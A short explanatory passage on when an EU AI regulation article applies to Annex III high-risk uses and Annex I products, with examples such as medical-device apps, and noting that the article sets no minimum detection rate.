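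The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A keyboard or photo album would normally be in neither group, but a phone app that counts as a medical device could be in the second. The article sets no minimum detection rate. The European Commission's non-binding summary says that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context, so developers have to justify the level of protection they choose.
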